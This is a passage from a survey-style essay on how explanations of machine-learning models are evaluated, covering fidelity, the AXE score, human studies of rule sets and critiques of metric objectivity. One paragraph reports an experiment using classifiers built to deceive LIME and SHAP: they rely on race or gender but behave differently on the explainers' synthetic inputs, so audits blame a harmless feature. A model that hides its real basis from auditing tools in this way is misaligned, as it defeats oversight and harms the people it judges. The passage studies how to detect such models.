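- *ROAD* fills the gaps with estimated values and needs no retraining. Its inventors had noticed that the shape of a gap can itself give away the class.
- *F-Fidelity* and *GOAR* are designed to make the scores less vulnerable to unnatural inputs.
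- *ETU*, the paper's own method, generates a new version of the video without the content in question and compares the result with random deletions of the same size.

Natural-looking replacements can make the score misleading when features are correlated. Suppose the bank's staff delete the postcode of a refused applicant with a past default and replace it with the postcode of a randomly chosen past defaulter. Of the 100 past defaulters, 80 live in listed postcodes, so the applicant is still refused four times out of five. The comprehensiveness of the true reason falls from 1 to 0.2 because the replacement usually puts back what the deletion removed. Deliberately choosing an unlisted postcode would give the right score, but it would create an applicant of a kind that is rare in the bank's records.

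### AXE: scoring reasons without altering any input

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose avoiding changed inputs altogether. They argue that a score based on artificial changes favours whichever explanation method makes the same changes. For example, if the score is the squared error of an explanation's predictions under random noise, a version of LIME finds the best possible explanation because it minimises that error. The results of *DocXEval* give this argument some support, since the best method overall was occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the change in output, much as most of the scores do.

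Rawal and colleagues want any score for feature-importance explanations to satisfy three principles:

- *Local contextualization:* the score should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
- *Model relativism:* it should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
- *On-manifold evaluation:* it should not change when the model's behaviour changes only on inputs unlike the real data.

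The third principle rules out PGI, PGU and similar scores. Comparing every explanation with one fixed list of true importances breaks the first two.

Their own score, AXE, works as follows:

1. Take the *n* features that an explanation ranks highest for one input.
2. Find the *k* real inputs most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the black box's output for the original input from its outputs for these neighbours.
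4. Repeat for every explained input. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "yes" whenever *x*₁ is positive, and data in four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the point (2, 2), an explanation that names *x*₁ scores about 1, because the neighbours it selects are all on the right-hand side, where the model answers "yes". An explanation that names *x*₂ selects neighbours from both upper clusters, half "yes" and half "no", and scores about 0.5. PGI scores both explanations zero until its random changes are large enough to move the point across the boundary, and by then many of the changed points lie outside the clusters.

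The main experiment used ten models, based on lending and crime data, that were built to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model uses race or gender to make predictions about real people but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that these methods attribute its predictions to a harmless "foil" feature. Rawal and colleagues scored explanations that named the protected feature and explanations that named a foil. AXE rated the true explanation better for all ten models, while PGI failed to do so for three and PGU for seven. PGI's result makes it look better than it is, because the test compared the protected feature only with the foils. In two further cases, PGI gave a much higher average to features that were neither. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, present the same results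 as a way to tell apart models that make similar predictions by different means.

AXE applies only to tables of data and to explanations that rank features for one decision. It requires a choice of *n* and *k*, although averaging over all values of *n* removes the need to choose *n*. Scores for single decisions are also coarse. For one diabetes prediction with *k* set to 5, Rawal and colleagues report scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for four explanation methods, so each score differs from the next by a single neighbour.

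The most serious limit of AXE is that it measures how well features predict the output, not whether the output depends on them. If all of the bank's applicants with the same default record count as neighbours, "past default" scores 0.96, the same as S1's fidelity. The true reason, "listed postcode", scores only slightly higher, at 1.00. No foil in the deception experiment scored above 0.77, so none was a close stand-in for the protected feature.

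If the two groups of applicants were identical, both reasons would score 1.00. A made-up application could distinguish between the two reasons, but the third principle would exclude it because no applicant like that appears in the data.

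## Whether the scores predict what people understand

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a formula as a substitute for testing with people only after an experiment has validated it. Both later joined Lage, Chen and colleagues to run such an experiment on rule sets. They tested which kinds of complexity make rules harder to use, so that designers would know which to penalise (*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, 2019).

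### Short rule sets are quicker to apply

Lage and colleagues wrote rules about imaginary aliens, because nobody has prior beliefs about what aliens need. Half of the experiments concerned meals and the other half medicines. Participants kept the rules in front of them and answered three kinds of question:

- *Simulation:* what would the rules recommend for this alien?
- *Verification:* does this recommendation agree with the rules?
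- *Counterfactual:* would the answer change if one fact about the alien were different?

One pair of experiments varied the size of the rule set, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and either 2 or 5 terms in the "then" part of each rule. Another pair varied the number of intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in several rules. Lage and colleagues either named such a concept and defined it on its own line, or wrote out its conditions each time. The last pair varied how often the conditions relevant to a question appeared in the rules.

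The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded the other 533, mainly for failing the practice questions. The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each "then" part | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
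| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Concepts have statistically significant effects for both medicines and meals, while repetition has no significant effect for either. Lage and colleagues write that lines and terms had significant effects only for meals, but they seem to have swapped medicines and meals. Their technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), gives p-values for lines of 0.00001 for medicines and 0.003 for meals, and 0.003 is not significant after their correction for the number of tests.

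No kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy, so by Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition, the ten-line rule sets were no less comprehensible than the two-line ones. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so participants probably took longer instead of making mistakes. Lage and colleagues had also excluded the people most likely to struggle, and even their ten-line rule sets were very short compared with the 12,802 rules that Lal and Mithal extracted from one small network.

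Participants rated longer rule sets as harder to use, by about 0.05 points per line on a five-point scale. They earned a fixed fee, so they may have disliked long rule sets partly because these lowered their hourly pay. The type of question mattered more than the length of the rule set. Counterfactual questions, which a refused loan applicant is likely to ask, took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and participants usually answered them less accurately.

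There is some evidence that the number of rules predicts reading time. The other size scores have less support. Lage and colleagues tested rule length by varying the "then" part, not the conditions that the usual score counts. They also suggest that designers have worried too much about overlap, since repetition hardly slowed anyone down. But rules can repeat a condition without overlapping, as S3's two rules do.

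New concepts added the most time, and none of the usual formulas includes them. Defining "listed postcode" reduces S2 from 40 rules to one, which probably still helps the reader. A new concept that saves only two or three lines may slow the reader down, because in these experiments each concept took as long to process as five or six lines. The comparison is slightly biased against concepts, though, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could presumably skip lines that did not apply.

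Layout can change how quickly people read a rule set without changing any of its size scores. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, showed about 300 people a set of 18 rules that predict the risk of an invented disease from minerals in the body. One group saw ordinary lines of text. Another saw the same text with a separate column for each mineral, so they could find every condition on calcium by looking down the page. When asked what the rules predicted for a given patient, the group with ordinary text took just over 40 seconds. The group with columns answered about 18 seconds faster, with almost the same accuracy. The estimates from the alien experiments imply that cutting a rule set from ten lines to two would save only eight or nine seconds, although the task was different.

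An older experiment did find that model size affects people's accuracy. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared several ways of presenting a model, and tables did best. According to a summary by Fürnkranz and colleagues, people answered questions about larger models more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues proposed that a model loses practical value beyond some level of complexity.

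### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the number of features instead of the number of rules. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula that used either two or eight features. Participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers chose the apartments and weights so that almost all the predictions were the same in every version, which means any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

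In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. For ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions, but those who saw the two-feature formula followed the predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature black box. The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it, because each bathroom added $350,000. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, although the weights revealed it.

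The weights probably distracted people from the apartment. In the last experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared among participants who also saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. A low feature count can therefore be a good proxy for how well people predict a model but a misleading one for how well they supervise it.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

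Other researchers have found that people sometimes prefer the larger model. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), who showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which was easier to understand. The students favoured larger models for data about labour, a subject they probably knew something about, and smaller models for data about contact lenses, which they probably did not. In an earlier study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

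Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments and collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people. The main test of rule length used 1,002 of these judgments. Each participant saw a shorter and a longer rule that made the same prediction and covered a similar number of cases, and said which was more plausible. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its odour, while the longer rule used its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

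| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

A positive correlation means that people preferred longer rules. The correlations for cities and mushrooms are statistically significant and the other two are not, so people showed no preference for short rules on any subject. The mushroom result is less reliable than it looks because the 250 judgments concern only ten pairs, and the longer rules in those pairs may have been more convincing for reasons other than their length.

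Some participants may also have misread the word "and". In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of people thought that a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who make this mistake tend to think that an extra condition makes a rule more probable. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with people screened by questions about rules with contradictory conditions. The correlation vanished for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). These questions screened out far more people than the original quiz had (44% against 13% for mushrooms), so the two groups may also have differed in ways other than how they understood "and".

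Most of the conflict with the earlier experiments comes from the participants' different tasks. Those who read about aliens had to apply the rules, so extra rules meant extra work, while those who read about mushrooms had to say which rule they found convincing, and extra conditions can look like extra evidence. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is very easy to apply, but a description that adds the tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a much better idea of the animal.

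This does not explain every result. Allahyari and Lavesson asked students about understanding rather than belief, and the students still sometimes chose the larger model. Lage and colleagues also mention a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations helped people accurately understand how a recommendation system worked. The number of rules may be a poor guide to that kind of understanding, even if it predicts how long people take to work through them.

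If the mushroom result held for loans, the bank could make S1 more persuasive by adding a few respectable conditions about income and savings that its model ignores. It could also print a score next to the rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. The success rate affected which rule people preferred (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films did not, although a success rate based on few films is much less reliable.

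### Correct explanations help some people

Baer and colleagues varied whether an explanation was correct, which none of these experiments did. They used a simulated classifier and showed 200 people graphs of lines that wandered up and down. In each line they had inserted either a peak, which made the classifier answer "A", or a valley, which made it answer "B". The rest of the line had bumps of about the same size, so the inserted one did not stand out. Coloured highlighting marked the part of the line that had supposedly determined the answer.

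Baer and colleagues centred the highlighting on the inserted peak or valley for one group. For the other groups, they shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the correct stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. These percentages are the "correctness" of the explanations. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the classifier's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the end, participants described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

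| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of ten percentage points or more. Accuracy was significantly lower with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, and it also fell significantly between 85% and 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, they found no significant fall and could rule out a fall of ten points or more.

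They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler reading is that people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The first two drops in accuracy were about seven and eight points, so a steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit the averages about as well as a threshold.

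The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others did little better than chance. With 70% or 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%, so correct explanations seem to have made high scores possible but not likely.

Of those 23 successful people, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described a wrong pattern, and 2 reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that some of the last 11 may have understood the pattern but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learned to respond to the highlighted shapes without working out what the classifier did. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a person can state the model's reasons. People's own judgments of their understanding were even weaker evidence. At 55% correctness, where accuracy was barely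 above chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the system worked, compared with 59% at full correctness.

The results concern correctness and provide little evidence about a surrogate's fidelity. Fidelity predicts, almost by definition, how well people can forecast a black box's outputs, provided they can apply the surrogate and the new cases resemble the old ones. But people can forecast well with S1 too, so an experiment in which they only predict outputs on ordinary cases cannot show that fidelity measures their understanding of the reasons for those outputs.

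Earlier studies with images found no clear connection between formulas and human performance. Baer and colleagues summarise three that compared existing explanation methods:

- Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the methods' scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help.
- Colin and colleagues found no clear link between correctness scores and people's ability to predict a model's output. On some data sets, people did worse with the explanations that scored higher.
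- Kares and colleagues compared three methods by formulas, by tasks and by people's ratings, and the three kinds of evaluation did not agree on the best one.

These studies are weak evidence that correctness makes no difference, because the methods also differed in how their explanations looked and how complicated they were, and people can often recognise what is in a picture without any explanation. When Morrison and colleagues gave people deliberately wrong explanations in a bird identification task, accuracy fell, especially among non-experts.

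### Explanations for fraud analysts

Predicting a classifier's answers is still an artificial task. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online shop. The shop's model gives each transaction a risk score, and analysts mainly review those with scores in the middle. They can approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

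The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. They first saw only the transaction data, and then the data with the model's risk score. In the remaining five conditions, they also saw six features that had supposedly pushed the score up or down. In three of these, the features came from an explanation method (LIME, TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees). The other two were controls, one with randomly chosen features and one with plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

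| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost through errors | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| … with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| … with LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| … with random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
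| … with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The first column of results reflects what mistakes cost the shop. A missed fraud counts as a loss of three times the transaction's value, and a wrongly declined sale as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The researchers assumed that senior colleagues always decided correctly but took ten minutes.

The risk score alone made the analysts much faster. Adding explanations from TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter slowed them down by about 16 and 14 seconds, respectively. None of the three methods significantly changed the revenue lost, the share of correct decisions or the share of frauds caught. The analysts still felt more confident with these explanations than with the score alone.

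The comparison with random features is the most relevant one for correctness scores, because random features should be much less correct as an explanation than those chosen by TreeSHAP. The analysts reported less confidence when they saw random features, but the researchers found no clear difference in the quality of the analysts' decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not calculate correctness scores, but if they had, a higher score would not have predicted better fraud detection in this experiment.

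Three years earlier, Jesus and colleagues had tested the same explanation methods with the same three analysts and concluded that explanations made their decisions more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things to bring the test closer to the analysts' actual job:

| | Jesus and colleagues (2021) | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent transactions | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the real rate |
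| Measure of success | accuracy, with all errors equal | revenue lost |
| Analysts' options | approve or decline | approve, decline or pass on |
| Transactions per condition | 200 to 300 | 500 |

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusion to these changes. The new measure of success cannot be the whole reason, because explanations did not significantly improve plain accuracy this time either. The realistic fraud rate, the third option, the larger sample and the analysts' previous experience with the task remain possible causes. The measure did matter for the risk score, which raised accuracy by almost six points but did not appreciably reduce the revenue lost, because the analysts caught hardly any more frauds with it.

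Only three analysts took part, and they worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP the first of the explanations and the two controls last. They may have learned to ignore the highlighted features by the end. With about 75 frauds per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. It still shows that an encouraging result may mean little if the test differs from the job. In another example that Amarasinghe and colleagues mention, anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in oxygen better with a model's predictions and explanations than without either. Nobody tested the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

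### Which scores can stand in for people

These experiments support the scores for some tasks and not for others:

| Score | Reasonable as a proxy for | Not validated for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules, between about two and ten | time needed to apply them | accuracy in applying them, how convincing they are |
| Conditions per rule | nothing tested directly | how convincing a rule is, where longer rules sometimes do better |
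| Overlap between rules | nothing tested directly | reading time, where repeated conditions had no clear effect |
| Number of features in a visible linear formula | ability to predict the model | following good advice, noticing mistakes |
| Large differences in correctness | ability to predict a simple classifier | small differences, ability to state the reasons |
| Fidelity | ability to predict similar cases, if people apply the surrogate without mistakes | ability to state the reasons |

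Researchers who report fewer rules can therefore claim that people will probably read them faster. To claim that people will understand the black box better, the researchers would have to run their own experiment and ask participants for the model's reasons as well as its outputs. None of these experiments validates any of the scores for decisions such as fraud review or loan refusal, so the bank would still have to test S1 and S2 on its own staff.

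## Why the numbers look more objective than they are

Experiments with people are slow, and their results change with the task and the participants. A score from a formula seems to avoid both problems. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) argues that once researchers define the true explanation mathematically and measure the distance to it, evaluation becomes "entirely objective" and no longer needs human studies. Vilone and Longo call their eight metrics for rule sets objective because they kept human intervention and expert knowledge out of the evaluation. The reasoning behind such claims runs roughly like this:

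1. A formula produces the score.
2. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number.
3. Therefore the score is free of human judgment.
4. Therefore the score settles which explanation is better.

The first two statements hold for nearly all the scores in use, if whoever repeats the calculation has the same data, settings and random numbers. This is useful because nobody can raise S1's fidelity from 96% to 99% by arguing. But the third statement does not follow from the first two, and the fourth would not follow even if the third were true.

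### Judgment before the calculation

People have to choose a formula and its inputs before they can calculate anything. Much depends on how they count rules and on which applicants they use to compute fidelity. Vilone and Longo made several further choices in their comparison of five rule-extraction methods:

- REFNE, one of the methods, keeps a rule only if its fidelity is above a threshold. They set the threshold at 50%, since this gave them rules for 14 of the 15 data sets and a fairly low number of rules on most of them.
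- They limited the size of TREPAN's trees to save computing time.
- They noted that a wrong diagnosis can cost lives, but left the cost of errors out of their metrics because it would require expert knowledge. Their metrics therefore treat all errors as equally bad, which is also a judgment.
- Before training the networks, they removed features until no two had a correlation above 0.66.

In the bank's records, a listed postcode and a past default have a correlation of 0.78, so this procedure would have removed one of them before anyone trained a model. This is a sensible way to prepare data for a network, but it also removes the situation in which S1 can be mistaken for a correct explanation. High fidelity on such data is therefore little evidence of how well a method handles correlated features.

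Each of these choices has a reason, but other reasonable choices would have produced different numbers. Everyone who repeated those calculations would have agreed on the results too.

### Repeatable and right

Social scientists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as social status or the quality of teaching. Their theory of measurement separates *reliability* ("can it be repeated?") from *validity* ("is it right?"). *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes these two questions from Quinn and colleagues. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random errors make a measurement unreliable and systematic errors make it invalid. Averaging over more cases reduces only the random errors. If the bank tested S1 on a million applicants like its first 1,000, it would get a more precise figure of about 96%, but S1 would still give the wrong reason.

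Jacobs and Wallach illustrate invalidity with American programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex health problems. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but the software that selected patients predicted the cost of their care instead. Anyone who adds up the same bills gets the same cost, but patients with poor access to care have lower bills than equally ill patients with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and traced this to the use of costs.

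A calculation can be repeatable and still give an unreliable measure. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of an experienced New York teacher whose score, from a formula based on pupils' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Rerunning the formula on the first year's results would have given 6 again, but the teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Fidelity has a similar fault as a measure of correctness, because S1's score changes with the mix of applicants even when S1 and the bank's model stay the same.

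Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Four of the aspects are especially useful for asking whether fidelity measures correctness:

- *Content validity:* does the measure include everything that belongs to the property? Fidelity includes the model's outputs but not what they depend on.
- *Discriminant validity:* does it pick up something else? Fidelity picks up correlations among the applicants.
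- *Predictive validity:* does it predict related facts that did not go into the calculation? In tests with known reasons, fidelity sometimes predicted which methods found them and sometimes stayed level while correctness collapsed.
- *Convergent validity:* does it agree with measures that somebody has already validated? Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with unvalidated measures gives a false sense of security. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with other risk scores that also treat arrests as if they were crimes.

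Fidelity is a valid measure of how often two models agree on the chosen inputs, but not of why they produce their outputs.

### Why people trust rules anyway

Porter (1996), a historian of science, suggests in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* why numbers can persuade people who have no evidence that the numbers are valid. Porter argues that people insist on impersonal rules when they distrust one another's judgment. In tax law, for example, nobody has discovered a formula for each citizen's fair share, but if the government just asked people to pay what was fair, many would plead hardship. A tax rule can work without being accurate if it is hard to bend.

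There is a similar reason to distrust research on explanations, because the inventors of a method usually also evaluate it. If they fix a formula in advance, they cannot print only the explanations that look convincing. This makes the evaluation objective in the sense of impartial, but not if they can choose the formula that suits them.

Porter describes how this happened with public works in the United States. A 1936 law allowed the Army Corps of Engineers to build a flood-control project only if its benefits exceeded its costs. The Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, then both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. They calculated its benefits differently, got contradictory results, and fought over the dam for more than a decade. The dispute increased the pressure for uniform methods. Such methods stop each agency from choosing its own calculation,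 but they can still get a dam's value wrong. Researchers are in much the same position as the two agencies when they can choose from the 41 groups of metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues counted.

### Adding the scores together

Combining several scores into one total might seem to avoid the choice between them. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, propose

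interpretability = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity,

where the three weights add up to 1. The parts are:

- *Predictivity:* 1 − (the model's error / the error of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average).
- *Stability:* the overlap between two rule sets that the algorithm learns from separate samples, which is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both sets.
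- *Simplicity:* the number of conditions in the simplest competing rule set divided by the number in this one.

Margot and Luta apply the formula to models that learn directly from data, so predictivity measures accuracy and not fidelity, but the arithmetic would be the same for surrogates. They say the weights should follow the analyst's objective, and set each to one third in their tests. The table shows their average results for predicting computer performance. The last two columns show the total recalculated with more weight on predictivity and the rest split equally.

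| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Total, equal weights | Total, predictivity 0.5 | Total, predictivity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | **0.57** | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| NodeHarvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.56 | **0.60** | 0.65 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Regression tree | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
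| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.55 | **0.71** |

Changing the weights changes the ranking, even though the measurements stay the same. SIRUS comes first with equal weights, but NodeHarvest overtakes it once the weight on predictivity passes about 0.36, and at 0.5 SIRUS is narrowly last. RuleFit is last with equal weights but comes first when the weight on predictivity is above 0.60.

Some results are less fragile. On data about students' grades, SIRUS was best or joint best on all three parts, so no choice of weights could put another method ahead of it. A total is safe in such a case but unnecessary, because the parts already show which method is best.

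The simplicity score also depends on which algorithms are compared. If the Covering Algorithm were removed from the table, SIRUS would become the simplest, and the simplicity scores of all the others would roughly quadruple. With equal weights, the regression tree would rise to about 0.66 and overtake NodeHarvest, at about 0.60, although neither had changed. Margot and Luta state that their score makes sense only within the set of algorithms compared. They also concede that it treats 100 rules of one condition as no harder than a single rule of 100 conditions, which they call debatable.

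A weighted total can prefer the wrong explanation of the bank's model. Suppose that S2 needs a separate rule for each of the 40 listed postcodes, and that some simplicity score gives it 0.50 and S1 0.90. Their fidelities are 1.00 and 0.96. If *w* is the weight on fidelity, the totals are

S1: 0.96*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*)
S2: 1.00*w* + 0.50(1 − *w*).

S1 scores higher whenever 0.40(1 − *w*) is greater than 0.04*w*, or when *w* is below 10/11 (about 0.91). With equal weights, S1 scores 0.93 and the correct explanation scores 0.75. The correct explanation scores higher only if fidelity has more than ten times the weight of simplicity.

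A weight also cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the score it multiplies. Suppose the bank measures fidelity as the improvement over "grant everyone", which is 0.60 for S1 and 1.00 for S2. S1 is then selected only if *w* is below 0.5. A weight of 0.7 selects S2 on this scale but S1 on the earlier one, although the explanations and applicants are the same.

### Ranking without explicit weights

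Vilone and Longo ranked their five methods on each of the eight metrics instead of combining the metrics in a weighted sum. They then used the Friedman test to check whether any method ranked consistently higher or lower than the rest. They found no significant difference at the 5% level on 14 of the 15 data sets. On the remaining one, which covers credit card defaults, they found weak evidence that REFNE was the worst. They concluded that no method is always superior.

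The ranking still contains weights, since every metric counts equally. The number of rules and their average length together count twice as much as fidelity. Ranks also ignore the size of differences, so a rule set that is larger by one rule loses as many places as one that is larger by thousands. C4.5Rule-PANE's good ranks on fidelity and bad ranks on size partly cancelled out. The test therefore doesn't show that the five methods are equally good for someone who needs fidelity more than brevity.

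Formulas do not prevent mistakes, either. Vilone and Longo reported a Friedman statistic of −1414 for all the data sets pooled together, but the statistic adds up squared differences between rank totals, so it can never be negative. They also call the number of rules the most informative metric because its values varied the most, but a metric's values can vary widely even if they contain no information about the quality of an explanation.

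The eight separate results are more useful than the overall ranking, and Vilone and Longo themselves recommend them for finding each method's strengths and weaknesses. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* similarly recommends evaluating its twelve properties of explanations independently.

### What formulas do better than people

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, considers user studies the less trustworthy option. People may be satisfied with an explanation whose logic differs from the model's, and researchers who hoped they would be will take their satisfaction as confirmation that the explanation is good. The bail experiment with law students supports this worry, since the misleading explanations would have scored highly in a study measuring only trust.

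Rosenfeld proposes four measures:

- *D*, the difference in performance between the black box and the best transparent model;
- *R*, a penalty for the number of rules;
- *F*, a penalty for the number of features;
- *S*, a penalty for explanations that change when the data change slightly.

Confirmation bias can still enter these measures through the person who sets up the calculation. Rosenfeld says the measures cannot suffer from it because they do not depend on the task or the explanation method, but that is true only of the calculation itself. The penalty for rules is λ × (number of rules − *c*), where *c* is the number of rules that go unpenalised. With λ = 0.005 and *c* = 1, a five-rule model with 95.5% accuracy scores 93.5% and loses to a one-rule model with 94% accuracy. With *c* = 5, it keeps its 95.5% and wins. Rosenfeld suggests that user studies could help to set λ and decide how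 large a *D* is acceptable, so the method depends on the kind of study it was supposed to improve on.

*D* also cannot detect the fault that Rosenfeld finds in user studies. Two models can perform equally well and still disagree, although Rosenfeld writes that they are equivalent if the difference in their performance is zero. If each misdiagnoses a different 1% of patients, they disagree about 2% of patients. Rosenfeld's opening example is about radiologists and a program that miss different cancers. The objection to studies of trust and satisfaction is sound, but researchers who know a model's reasons can instead ask people what those reasons are and check their answers.

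Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, make a more modest case for formulas, as a way to save money when choosing which explanations to include in a user study. This works only if the formula keeps the right candidates, and one of their own tests shows how it can fail. They used LIME to explain a decision by a small decision tree, whose rules they could read, that identifies which medieval scribe copied part of a Bible. On the original data, LIME ranked the right features at the top and correctly showed whether each counted for or against the tree's answer, but its R² was only 0.13. After they overwrote three random features with a meaningless value, LIME gave incorrect results, and its R² rose to 0.39. Screening by R² would have discarded the better explanation. The example concerns a single decision, so it does not show how often this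 happens.

The best argument for formulas is that readers can check them. Anyone who doubts Margot and Luta's weights can recalculate the totals from their published averages, and anyone with access to the bank's model can test S1 on other applicants. Readers can't do the same with a researcher's impression that an explanation looks convincing. They still need separate evidence, though, that the number a formula produces measures what its name suggests.

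### Do the alternatives escape judgment?

The results of studies with people depend on who takes part, and *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) calls such studies less objective than formulas for that reason. But fidelity depends in the same way on which applicants the evaluator includes. Studies with people also require choosing a task and a measure of success, and in the experiment with fraud analysts, whether the risk score seemed to help depended on the measure chosen.

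Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, review both kinds of evaluation and criticize how researchers use them. User studies often contradict one another, partly because their results depend on context, which researchers tend to neglect. Repeating such a study with a new design is expensive, whereas researchers can calculate an extra metric at any time. Testing a whole system at once also makes failures hard to diagnose, since people may do badly because the stated reasons are wrong or because they are presented poorly.

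Sokol and Vogt therefore recommend testing the parts separately before testing the whole, as software engineers do. Researchers would mainly use metrics to check the algorithm that extracts the reasons, and people to check how well the presentation works. This distinguishes explanations that are effective but incorrect, which are dangerous, from those that are correct but ineffective, which are wasted effort.

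The bank could divide the work this way, testing S1's reasons with made-up applications and asking its staff only whether they can use S2 with its 40 postcodes. Someone would still have to choose the metric for the algorithm, and S1 would do well if they chose fidelity. The two parts are also not always separate, because limiting the number of rules for the reader's sake can make an algorithm return S1 instead of S2. Sokol and Vogt also hold that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation needs only algorithmic tests, because the type has already been tested with users. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that the results of user studies often do not carry over to other contexts.

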